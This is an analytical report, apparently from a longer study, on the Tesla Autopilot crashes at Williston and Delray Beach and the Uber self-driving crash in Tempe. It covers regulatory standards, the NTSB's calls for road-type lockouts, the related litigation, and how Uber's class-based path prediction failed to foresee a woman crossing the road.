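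The standard's list of test equipment includes a vehicle, an adult mannequin, a child mannequin and the steel plate, but no bicycle. The League of American Bicyclists' *NHTSA Webinar Slides* (2023) says the group had been asking since 2015 for crash-avoidance technology that protects cyclists, and that NHTSA still had not proposed a test for it. The standard defines the pedestrian mannequin but not "pedestrian", so it does not settle whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as one. In ordinary English that person does, and the general duty to brake for pedestrians would then protect them. But the required tests would not reveal a car that brakes for the mannequin but fails to detect a person whose outline includes a bicycle.

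Even these requirements may come later than planned. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the case was still on hold in April 2026. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it explains that model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and asks for data on needless braking. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay".

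The deadline concerns how well automatic emergency braking (AEB) must work, since most new cars already have it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on December 2 that the manufacturers had fulfilled the last part of their 2016 promise. That promise required only that a car slow down in certain low-speed rear-end tests.

### Crossing tests in Europe

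Euro NCAP, the European counterpart of NHTSA's consumer program, has gone further on crossing traffic. Its star ratings cannot keep a car off the market, but carmakers compete for good scores. In 2020 it added a test in which the car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. This reverses the roles at Williston, where the Tesla went straight and the truck turned. A test from 2023 is closer to the Williston crash, because the car drives straight while another vehicle crosses in front of it at a junction. This is essentially the straight crossing case that the American engineers had set aside in 2011. The target is a dummy passenger car, though, so a good score does not show that the car would brake for the side of a trailer with open road visible underneath.

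Euro NCAP has tested braking for pedestrians since 2016 and for cyclists, whom FMVSS 127 omits, since 2018. Both sets of tests include people crossing the road. But in the 2023 tests, the pedestrian dummy has no bicycle and the cyclist dummy is riding one, so neither represents a person walking a bicycle across the road.

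## Why could Autopilot be used where traffic crosses?

Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on almost anywhere the car could detect lane markings. The Williston driver used it on a road where trucks turned across traffic. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in nearly the same way at Delray Beach, Florida.

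A braking system built for rear-end collisions is better suited to limited-access roads, such as interstates, where vehicles enter and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses. Almost all vehicles there are travelling the same way, so software that recognises only those vehicles covers most of the hazards. In Zave and Jackson's formula, "no traffic crosses" is one of the assumptions in D. Tesla wrote this assumption down, but only as advice to drivers, so whether it held on a given trip depended on where the driver used the system.

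### What the manual advised and what the software allowed

The NTSB divided the limits on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the car enforced, and soft constraints, which were advice to the driver. The limits on road type were soft. One passage of the manual restricted automatic steering to "highways and limited-access roads", and another restricted it further, to freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. The manual also warned against using the cruise control on city streets or around bicycles and pedestrians. Its ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

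Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, pointed out in a concurring statement that the first wording was ambiguous because the road at Williston is arguably a highway. He added that very few owners read the manual and that some open it only twice a year, to reset the clock.

Autopilot's hard constraints applied to the driver and the car's speed, not to whether traffic could cross the road. The driver had to fasten the seat belt and, after some minutes, touch the wheel. If the software could not determine the speed limit, it capped the cruising speed at 45 mph. It also used map data to sort roads into "preferred" and "non-preferred", but in the version on the crashed car this seems to have affected only the top speed.

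The driver used both kinds of road on his last trip. He set out from Cedar Key on State Road 24, a two-lane road with a 60 mph limit. The software classed it as non-preferred because it had no centre divider, but still allowed Autopilot at up to 5 mph over the limit. For almost 29 minutes before he left that road, he had the cruise control set to 70 mph, but the software presumably held the car to 65. He then turned onto US-27A, a preferred road, where the software would have allowed up to 90 mph, 25 mph over the limit. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and neither road was limited-access.

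Traffic regularly crossed US-27A, which had intersections, private driveways and entrances to businesses. Florida's transportation department counted 84 crashes in five years on the ten miles around the crash site, four of them fatal.

The "preferred" label seems to have depended on the centre divider. A divider protects against oncoming traffic, but it doesn't stop vehicles from crossing at a gap. The 60-foot median at Williston had an opening about 130 feet long where the truck turned. The manual's two passages and the software's label therefore described three different sets of roads. Only the requirement for ramps clearly excluded US-27A, and the software did not apply it.

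In September 2016 Tesla made the timing of Autopilot's hands-off warnings depend partly on road class. On a preferred road, a driver going faster than 45 mph with no vehicle ahead got the first warning after two minutes. The NTSB noted that Autopilot could still operate on any road with adequate lane markings.

### The argument for a lockout

The NTSB reasoned that since Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, Tesla could define its operational design domain as limited-access roads and prevent drivers from engaging it anywhere else. NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles had applied design domains mainly to Level 3 and above. The NTSB argued that they were just as important at Level 2, because less capable systems have more limits. It also thought the restriction was feasible, since the Tesla already used GPS, map data and speed signs read by its camera to identify the type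 of road.

In its September 2017 report, the NTSB asked Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo to add safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had added these safeguards, and two trade associations to alert their other members about them.

The case for locking out Autopilot where traffic crosses depends on drivers watching the road less when the car steers itself. Ordinary cruise control can't detect crossing traffic either, but nobody proposes to disable it on rural highways, and a trailer across the road is no harder for the driver to see when Autopilot is on. By 2017 there was fairly good evidence that drivers do watch the road less. The NTSB cited research going back to 1993 on how poorly people monitor automation, and the Williston driver had not reacted to a truck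 that he could have seen for several seconds.

A lockout also deprives drivers of any benefit the system gives them on the excluded roads, and map errors could switch the system off on a suitable road or allow it on an unsuitable one.

### How Tesla and NHTSA replied

The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* quotes Tesla as saying that design-domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB countered that SAE's guidance does treat the design domain of a Level 2 system as limited. By February 2021, it had rated Tesla's response unacceptable and the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable.

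Tesla's position is consistent with Level 2 automation, where the driver supervises. It is harder to reconcile with a manual that named the roads Tesla intended the system for. If the driver alone decides which roads are acceptable, the manual's description does not limit where the car lets the driver use the system.

NHTSA (2018) also declined, writing in a February letter that it had "no current plans" to develop a verification method and would use its powers over defects if it found a pattern of trouble. NHTSA (2020) gave fuller reasons in a second letter. It noted that conditions of use include speed, weather, lighting and traffic as well as road type. Level 2 systems also differ widely, and manufacturers change them through software updates. US safety standards must be objective and practicable, because manufacturers certify their own cars against them. If a system works only on mapped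 roads, engineers cannot safely test its other limits on a track. The agency called the goal "potentially impractical" and thought it unlikely to change the technology available.

These are good reasons not to attempt a single test for every condition, but they are weaker objections to a test of road type alone, the condition that mattered at Williston. An inspector could drive a car onto a highway with junctions and see whether the system engaged.

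The NTSB called NHTSA's reliance on its defect powers misguided, because it meant waiting for problems to occur. It also faulted NHTSA's first Tesla investigation, which closed in January 2017, for not looking thoroughly at how far drivers misused Autopilot and what would happen if they kept using it outside its design domain. In its June 2020 letter, NHTSA wrote that it had not found that a new defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted.

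### Delray Beach, March 1, 2019

By then a second driver, 50-year-old Jeremy Banner, had died under a crossing trailer. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes his 2018 Tesla Model 3 heading south on US Highway 441 at 6:17 a.m. A tractor-trailer came out of a farm's private driveway, slowed at the stop sign without fully stopping, and began to cross the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint at 69 mph. Neither Banner nor the car had braked. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the car coasted about 1,680 feet farther.

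*Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed, gives more detail about what happened just before the crash. About ten seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 1,000 feet from the truck's path, Banner set the cruise control to 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit. He then switched on the automatic steering. The car detected no input at the wheel or pedals in the last eight seconds before the crash.

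Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that that five-mile stretch has about 34 intersections and private driveways. A car traveling at 69 mph passes one roughly every eight seconds.

Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and automatic braking to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. CleanTechnica's *NTSB Finds Plenty Of Blame To Go Around In Tesla Autopilot Deaths* (2020) also quotes the company as saying that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or threat. Tesla added that eight seconds without hands on the wheel was too short to trigger a warning.

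By 2018 Tesla had replaced the Williston car's single camera and Mobileye software with several cameras and its own vision software, while still using a forward radar, so Mobileye's dataset of rear views can't explain the Delray Beach crash. The bright sky that Tesla blamed in 2016 can't explain it either, because the sun had not yet risen. The Williston car's records don't show that it detected the truck, whereas "not consistently" suggests that the Model 3's cameras detected the truck at Delray Beach some of the time. However, neither system's braking was designed for crossing vehicles.

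Each road had a median and let vehicles enter or cross from the side, so each failed to meet the manual's requirement for ramps.

The Delray Beach crash also makes it harder to believe Musk's claim that the 2016 radar update would probably have prevented the Williston crash. At Delray Beach, a newer Tesla with radar drove into the side of a trailer without braking. The hardware had changed, so this was not a direct test of the update.

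In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB again named a truck driver who failed to yield and a car driver who relied too much on automation. This time it also said that Tesla contributed to the crash by failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for and by letting the driver disengage from driving. It listed NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying such limits as another contributing factor. Tesla and NHTSA had both declined the NTSB's earlier advice on such limits.

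A lockout would have made more difference here than stricter monitoring of the driver's hands. A European rule that the NTSB had cited in 2017 called for a first warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving, and Banner's car went only eight seconds without detecting any input. If Autopilot had been locked out on US 441, he would have been steering, though nobody can know whether he would have seen the truck in time.

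### The Banner lawsuit

Banner's widow, Kim Banner, sued Tesla in Palm Beach County, and the case produced sworn testimony about Autopilot's design. Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023) quotes an engineer, Chris Payne, who testified in 2021 that the company knew of the potential for cross traffic but that Autopilot "at the time was not designed to detect that". A second engineer, Nicklas Gustafsson, gave a similar account. According to the engineers, Tesla made no changes to account for crossing traffic in the nearly three years between the two crashes. Their account is compatible with the radar update if Tesla meant the update to help with large obstacles in general.

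Tesla answered that it had been open about Autopilot's limits. Before Banner could use automatic steering for the first time, he had to accept a message describing it as designed for highways with a centre divider, clean lane markings and "no cross-traffic". The message was much plainer than the 2016 manual. The company also argued that Banner was a software engineer who knew cars well and had declined to buy the option it sold as "Full Self Driving Capability".

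In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, allowed the family to seek punitive damages. WGCU's *Judge says evidence shows Tesla and Elon Musk knew about flawed autopilot* (2023) reports that he called the crash "eerily similar" to the one in 2016. He based his decision partly on Tesla's failure to restrict the system to limited-access highways without cross traffic. He also cited Tesla's failure to fix the cross-traffic problem or warn of it adequately, and its decision to monitor drivers' attention by measuring force on the steering wheel instead of using a camera.

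A Florida appeals court reversed his decision on February 26, 2025. Punitive damages in Florida require negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter, and Judge Kuntz wrote that the evidence did not meet that standard. The court described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and said it complied with all industry and regulatory standards and came with repeated warnings. It said Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and "that did not exist".

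That last argument applies better to detecting crossing traffic than to restricting which roads the system could be used on. The NTSB had written in 2017 that cars could already determine whether a road suited their systems, and NHTSA discussed Level 2 systems that worked only on mapped roads in its 2020 letter. Compliance with standards is also weak evidence here, because no federal standard limited where drivers could use a Level 2 system.

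The ruling concerned only punitive damages, so the family could still have taken its other claims to trial. Instead, the two sides settled on confidential terms, according to a July 7, 2025 court filing reported in Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* (2025). No jury decided whether the missing road restriction made the car defective.

A jury did rule soon afterwards on another 2019 Florida crash, also at a junction. WYSU's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) describes how a Model S sped through a T-intersection near Key Largo and hit a parked SUV, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her companion. According to DW, the jury ordered Tesla to pay a third of the compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. Tesla said the driver was solely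 responsible. In July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief supporting Tesla's appeal.

### The 2023 recall

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, NHTSA opened its next investigation of Autopilot on August 13, 2021, about 14 months after the agency's letter to the NTSB. The investigation led to a recall. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a defect report covering every version of its automatic steering, in about two million cars. The recall notice, quoted in Automotive Fleet, acknowledged that the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. Tesla repeated that it intended the feature for controlled-access highways and a fully attentive driver.

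The remedy was a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* lists more prominent alerts, additional checks when drivers use the feature outside controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The car thus supervised its driver more closely on some roads than on others, as it had to a lesser degree since 2016, but the update did not block the system where traffic crosses. Tesla had remedied nearly 98% of the cars by October 2024 (NHTSA, 2025).

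NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the crash analysis behind the recall. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those.

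One of the fatal crashes closely resembled Williston and Delray Beach. In July 2023, near Warrenton, Virginia, a 2023 Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA found that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot had weak checks on driver engagement and very permissive limits on its use. Tesla could correct this by strengthening the checks or restricting where the system works, and the recall relied mainly on stronger checks. NHTSA did not break down the 211 frontal crashes by road type, so its figures can't show how many a road restriction would have prevented. *Tesla Recalls Over 2 Million Cars Equipped With Autopilot* cites a Washington Post investigation of eight crashes on roads outside the manual's limits, which is enough to show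 a pattern but not how common such crashes are.

NHTSA later opened a query into whether the recall remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes. After a fatal crash in Philadelphia in March 2024, the NTSB identified deficiencies in Ford's partial automation and an "overall lack of guidelines" for such systems, according to its *Partial Automation Investigations*. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists the 2017 requests for road limits and for a way to verify them, and marks only the request to the trade associations as closed.

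## Why did Uber's software not predict that the woman would cross its path?

Uber's software predicted an object's path mainly from its class, and it never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, which showed her walking towards the car's lane. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered people crossing elsewhere.

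### How the software turned a class into a path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the Tempe investigation, sets out the rules. Once the software had put an object in one of its four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other"), it assigned a goal, the typical destination of an object of that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along the lane, and so did a bicycle. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, its stored past positions, to generate several possible paths. In outline:

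predicted path = f(goal of the class, positions since the class last changed)

The second term is limited in this way because the software ignored an object's earlier positions once it reclassified the object. Just after reclassifying it, the software could use only the goal and the current position.

The software assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other". It treated the object as static at its latest position, and as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and kept classifying them as pedestrians.

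Predicting from classes makes sense in ordinary traffic. A car on a bend nearly always follows the bend, so its lane is a better guide to its path than a straight line through its last few positions. Uber's reason for discarding the history is less clear, and the NTSB doesn't give one. It may have been to avoid calculating a false speed by joining the positions of two different objects, such as a parked car and a person stepping out from behind it. This is consistent with the final report, which describes the software as treating Herzberg as a new object after each change of class. But when the software could not settle on a class for an object, it also lost the record of how the object was moving.

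The software classified objects by combining lidar, radar and camera data, and it gave more weight to recent observations. This weighting may have made the classifications less stable, because a new reading could displace an older one, but the investigators did not say whether it had this effect at Tempe.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's timeline comes from data that the car recorded. Radar produced the first classification and lidar produced all the later ones.

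| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Not considered in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | New object with no history or speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | History lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Expected to stay beside the car's lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane | History lost several times |
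| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | History lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Expected to stay beside the car's lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan fails, emergency recognised, braking held back for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
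| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

"Pedestrian" does not appear in the class column. The software changed its classification of her at least five times, not counting the several changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

The sensors detected her early enough. Radar picked her up when the car was about 350 feet away, and lidar did 0.4 seconds later, at about 324 feet, which is roughly the limit of its range.

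The software classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. For most of that time, it had some tracking history and could have detected her sideways movement, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to its goal for bicycles than to about a second of contrary evidence. The NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on more factors than the table shows, so this is an inference from the recorded output, not a documented rule.

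At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software had gone back to treating her as a static unknown object. It planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so this would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds, the plan was no longer possible.

The software then labelled her a bicycle again and recognised the emergency, because she was already in the car's lane. But it predicted that she would move along that lane, as if she were a cyclist riding ahead of the car. The timeline never shows the software predicting that she would walk across the road.

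### Where a straight line would have put her

The NTSB's measurements of the road can be used to estimate how fast she was walking and where simple extrapolation would have placed her. The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. From the right-hand kerb, it had a 4-foot bicycle lane, two through lanes of 13.6 feet each, and 19.8 feet next to the median where two left-turn lanes were beginning to form. The left through lane therefore began 19.8 feet from the median kerb, and the right through lane, where the Uber car was driving, began 33.4 feet from it.

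Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb at 5.6 seconds before impact, and she had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. Her speed was therefore roughly

(19.8 − 10) / (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 5.8 feet per second

At that speed she would need about 2.4 seconds to cross the 13.6-foot lane. She would therefore have reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software recorded her as partly in the car's path.

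The damage to the car is another rough check. At the same speed, she would have been about 42 feet from the median kerb at impact, some two feet right of the middle of the car's lane. If the car was near the middle of its lane, the damage should be slightly right of centre, and the NTSB found it slightly towards the passenger side. The starting positions are approximate, so the agreement is partly luck, but both checks are consistent with her walking at a steady pace in a nearly straight line.

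Herzberg crossed at a brisk but ordinary pace. Uber (2020) reported an average speed of 1.39 metres per second for 2,404 street crossings that its cars had observed. Herzberg's speed was about 1.8 metres per second. The company's published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.36, which puts her roughly one standard deviation above the average. A separate group of people who jogged across averaged about 2.7 metres per second.

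The software could calculate Herzberg's sideways speed only from her tracking history, a series of past positions. Lidar measures distance, and radar measures speed only along its line of sight, as at Williston. When radar first detected her, she was walking almost at right angles to that line, so her walking shortened the distance to the car by only about half a foot per second.

A very short history does not help much, because every measured position contains some error. If the errors in two measurements are independent and of similar size, then

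typical error in speed ≈ √2 × error in position / time between measurements

Suppose each measured position is wrong by 0.3 feet, a figure invented for illustration. A speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart would typically be wrong by about 4 feet per second, which is most of Herzberg's walking speed. If the positions were a full second apart, the error would fall to about 0.4 feet per second. The software changed her class several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, so it rarely had more than a few tenths of a second of history.

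### How early the car had to brake

The software could not safely wait until she entered the lane, because the car could not have stopped in the remaining distance under Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up. The following illustrative calculation assumes a constant speed of 20 m/s (about 45 mph) until braking begins, and no delay in computing or in the brakes.

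- Deceleration takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum.
- In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 ≈ 25.7 metres.
- From the remaining 15.1 m/s, it needs another 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres to stop.

The total is about 42 metres, which a car at 20 m/s covers in 2.1 seconds. Braking therefore had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about three feet from the car's lane. She entered the lane about 0.6 seconds later, when the car could no longer stop within Uber's limits, so the software had to predict that she would enter it.

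The jerk limit accounts for about a third of that 2.1 seconds. If the car could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have stopped in 29 metres, and braking could have begun as late as 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same calculation gives 32 metres and 1.6 seconds.

The car didn't have to stop, since slowing down would have given her more time to get out of the way, but this makes little difference under the original limits. If the car had begun braking 2.0 seconds before impact, it would have reached the same spot 0.8 seconds later, at about 12 mph. She would have just been leaving the far side of the lane, and the rear of the bicycle might still have been in the way.

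The car could have braked much more gently if it had started earlier. When she entered the left through lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres (243 feet) away. A deceleration of about 3 m/s², less than half of what Uber allowed, would have stopped it in 73 metres even with the jerk limit.

The software could have slowed the car a little while it was unclear whether the woman would stop, and sped up again if she did, but only if crossing was among the paths it considered. The objection that a straight-line prediction would often be wrong is mainly an argument against hard braking. Many people walk towards a traffic lane and then wait at its edge, and Arizona law requires anyone crossing outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. A car that braked hard for all of them would be unpleasant to ride in and would surprise the drivers behind it.

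### The wrong class, the lost history and the missing goal

The NTSB attributed the failed prediction to a combination of three problems: the software could not identify the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history when her class changed, and it could not assign a goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The agency did not rank these problems or ask what effect each would have had alone, but the software's design rules allow a partial answer.

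The lack of a crossing goal probably would not, by itself, have kept the software from predicting that she would cross. If the software had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted a midblock crossing from her observed speed and direction. The investigators wrote only that it "might" do so, so it is unclear how reliably or how early it would have. A crossing goal would still have helped, because the software would have included a crossing among her expected paths as soon as it identified her as a pedestrian.

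The history rule could not have caused the failure by itself either, because it discarded her earlier positions only when her class changed. With a stable and correct label, the software would have kept all her positions. Because of the rule, uncertainty about her class also made her movement harder to predict.

Even without the other two problems, the wrong class could probably have kept the software from predicting that she would cross the car's path. If the software had labelled her "other" throughout, it would have treated her as static until she was in the car's path, however much history it had. If it had labelled her a bicycle throughout, it would have had a long history but would also have given her the goal of continuing along the lane. The timeline suggests that this goal determined the prediction for about a second, but it might not have done so after five seconds of steady sideways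 movement. A crossing goal for pedestrians would not have applied to her in either case.

This makes the misclassification the most important of the three, but it would have mattered far less if the software had not tied its predictions of motion so closely to an object's class. The sensors recorded an object moving towards the car's lane at a steady speed. A program that extended the object's path in a straight line could have predicted the conflict without knowing whether it was a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley. Salay and Czarnecki's distinction between detecting pedestrians and detecting obstacles applies to prediction as well as detection.

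It is less clear why the software misclassified her. One passage of the final report says it never classified her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk". Read literally, this means the software could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks, which is unlikely because its design included a rule for objects classified as pedestrians away from crosswalks. The report's analysis gives another reason, that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Most likely, the lack of a crosswalk helps explain the wrong prediction, and the misclassification has no specific documented explanation.

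Uber's later test suggests that the sensor data were good enough. The company ran the data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which had changed the history rule and added a crossing goal, among other things. It reported that this version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before. Because the test combined all these changes, it does not show which one would have prevented the crash.

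### What Uber knew about people crossing midblock

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times before the crash, according to the final report. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, which covers staffing and training, says only that the Tempe operators had driven it "thousands of times". By either count, Uber had a lot of experience with the route. The operator in the crash had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

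Operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving. The final report gives the frequency as "routinely" in its account of operator training but "occasionally" in its analysis. Uber prepared trainees for such crossings on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. The training also covered bicyclists, animals and drivers who broke the rules.

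The site also gave some reason to expect people to cross there. The median beside it had an X-shaped brick surface that looked like a footpath, and four signs told people not to cross. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists in a day along about 500 feet of the road, which had no pavements. A nearby concert probably inflated that count, and the city did not record how many people crossed. It had no record of a pedestrian injured on that stretch in the previous ten years.

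Uber had ways of passing this experience on to its engineers. Operators could mark unusual events or odd software behaviour on a tablet, and the company regularly reviewed segments of camera footage as part of development. The investigators do not say whether anyone used these channels to report people crossing midblock, or whether the engineers had considered the case and postponed it. The company knew about the scenario, because it trained operators for it, but its software had no goal for a person crossing midblock.

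Uber's rules therefore contained a scenario assumption, that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and the company had good reason to know it was often false. The assumption resembles the law on how pedestrians should behave. Arizona forbids pedestrians to cross where Herzberg did, outside a marked crosswalk between adjacent intersections with traffic signals. But the state also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway. To meet that requirement, a car has to predict what pedestrians actually do, including when they break the law.

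This specification can be called implicit only in a limited sense. Programmers must have written the rules about goals and history into the software, so the behaviour did not emerge unnoticed from examples. The missing part was a requirement to check those rules against, such as one that the car must anticipate people crossing anywhere on its route. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but it did not report whether Uber had a written requirement on jaywalking that the design failed to meet.

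### Was there a gap in the training data?

A shortage of training examples could explain why the software never classified Herzberg correctly. People pushing bicycles across a road at night are much rarer than people walking on pavements or riding along a lane. If Uber's training recordings contained few of them, a model might switch between labels when one appeared, as the software did at Tempe.

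However, the NTSB does not mention training data when describing the software. It explains the sensors, classes, goals and braking limits in detail, but not which recordings Uber used to develop its classifier or how many showed a person with a bicycle. Its final report refers to machine learning only in general terms, as one reason to expect errors during development. At Williston, by contrast, NHTSA identified a dataset of rear images as a limit on what the camera could recognise. The claim that Uber's dataset had a gap is therefore an inference from the software's behaviour.

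Other explanations fit that behaviour about as well. The preference for recent observations may have made the labels unstable, or the model may have been too weak to use the examples it had. The people who labelled the recordings may have been inconsistent about whether someone pushing a bicycle was a pedestrian or a bicyclist. Distance may explain the early errors, because an object 300 feet away reflects few laser pulses, but the software still labelled her "other" when she was less than 100 feet from the car.

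Uber's public account of its repairs does not establish why its software failed to predict that the woman would cross its path. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), the company said it had shortened the delay between observation and action, measured the speed of erratically moving objects sooner, and improved detection in low visibility. It also described a new way of handling uncertainty that considered many possible outcomes. Retraining on new examples may have contributed to the better detection, but the article mentions no gap in the old training data.

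The company's 2020 post is more informative about training data, but it describes work done after the crash. Uber said it searched recordings of real traffic for examples to train its perception and prediction models, and used the measurements to write requirements. It defined a street crossing as a person entering a driving lane and leaving the road on a different side, with or without a crosswalk. Herzberg's walk would have met this definition if she had reached the other side. But the 2,404 crossings came from 312 miles of driving in one neighbourhood, mostly on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., and Uber noted that none took place at night. The sample was only a demonstration of the method, so it doesn't show how many night crossings the company had in its full collection, in 2020 or in 2018.

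## Did the investigators blame perception?

The NTSB did not name perception as the probable cause of either crash. In both cases it put human failures first and treated the software's failure to recognise what was in the road as a limitation that people should have expected and guarded against. This is an alternative to the explanation that the crashes came from unwritten specifications. The Tempe evidence supports the NTSB's explanation fairly well, because several safeguards could have saved Elaine Herzberg even though Uber's software never classified her correctly.

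### Two drivers at Williston

The NTSB's finding of probable cause for the Williston crash combined two failures. The truck driver did not yield the right of way, and the car driver did not react to the truck because of "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". The NTSB also found that Autopilot's "operational design" contributed to this overreliance by permitting "his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and letting him use the system against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

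The truck driver had a duty to yield, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to do so. He could see about 1,132 feet of the road the Tesla was on. A witness driving behind him saw the car for several seconds before the trailer blocked the view. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient in marijuana, but the investigators could not determine whether it had impaired him. His failure to yield was part of the probable cause, and no change to the Tesla's software would have removed it, although better software might have prevented the death.

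The evidence of the car driver's inattention comes mainly from the steering wheel. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, the car detected his hands on the wheel on seven occasions, for a total of 25 seconds. At one point it went almost six minutes without detecting them. Seven times it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime. It never reached the louder chime that came next, so he was presumably touching the wheel each time just long enough to stop the warnings. The investigators could not determine what he was doing instead of watching the road. They found no evidence that he was using his phone or a laptop, but their examinations were inconclusive because the phone and one laptop were damaged.

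The NTSB stated in only one of its 13 findings that the system did not identify the truck. It discussed the car's collision warning and automatic braking under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash". Braking in time would have affected the crash a great deal, so the agency presumably meant that neither function had malfunctioned, since Tesla had not designed them for crossing traffic. NHTSA had found no defect for similar reasons. Once investigators accept that a system worked as designed, they take its blind spots as given and mainly ask who should have been watching.

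### The operator and the company at Tempe

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency (the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that rarely fails). The other factors it named were that the impaired pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and that the Arizona transportation department's oversight of testing was insufficient.

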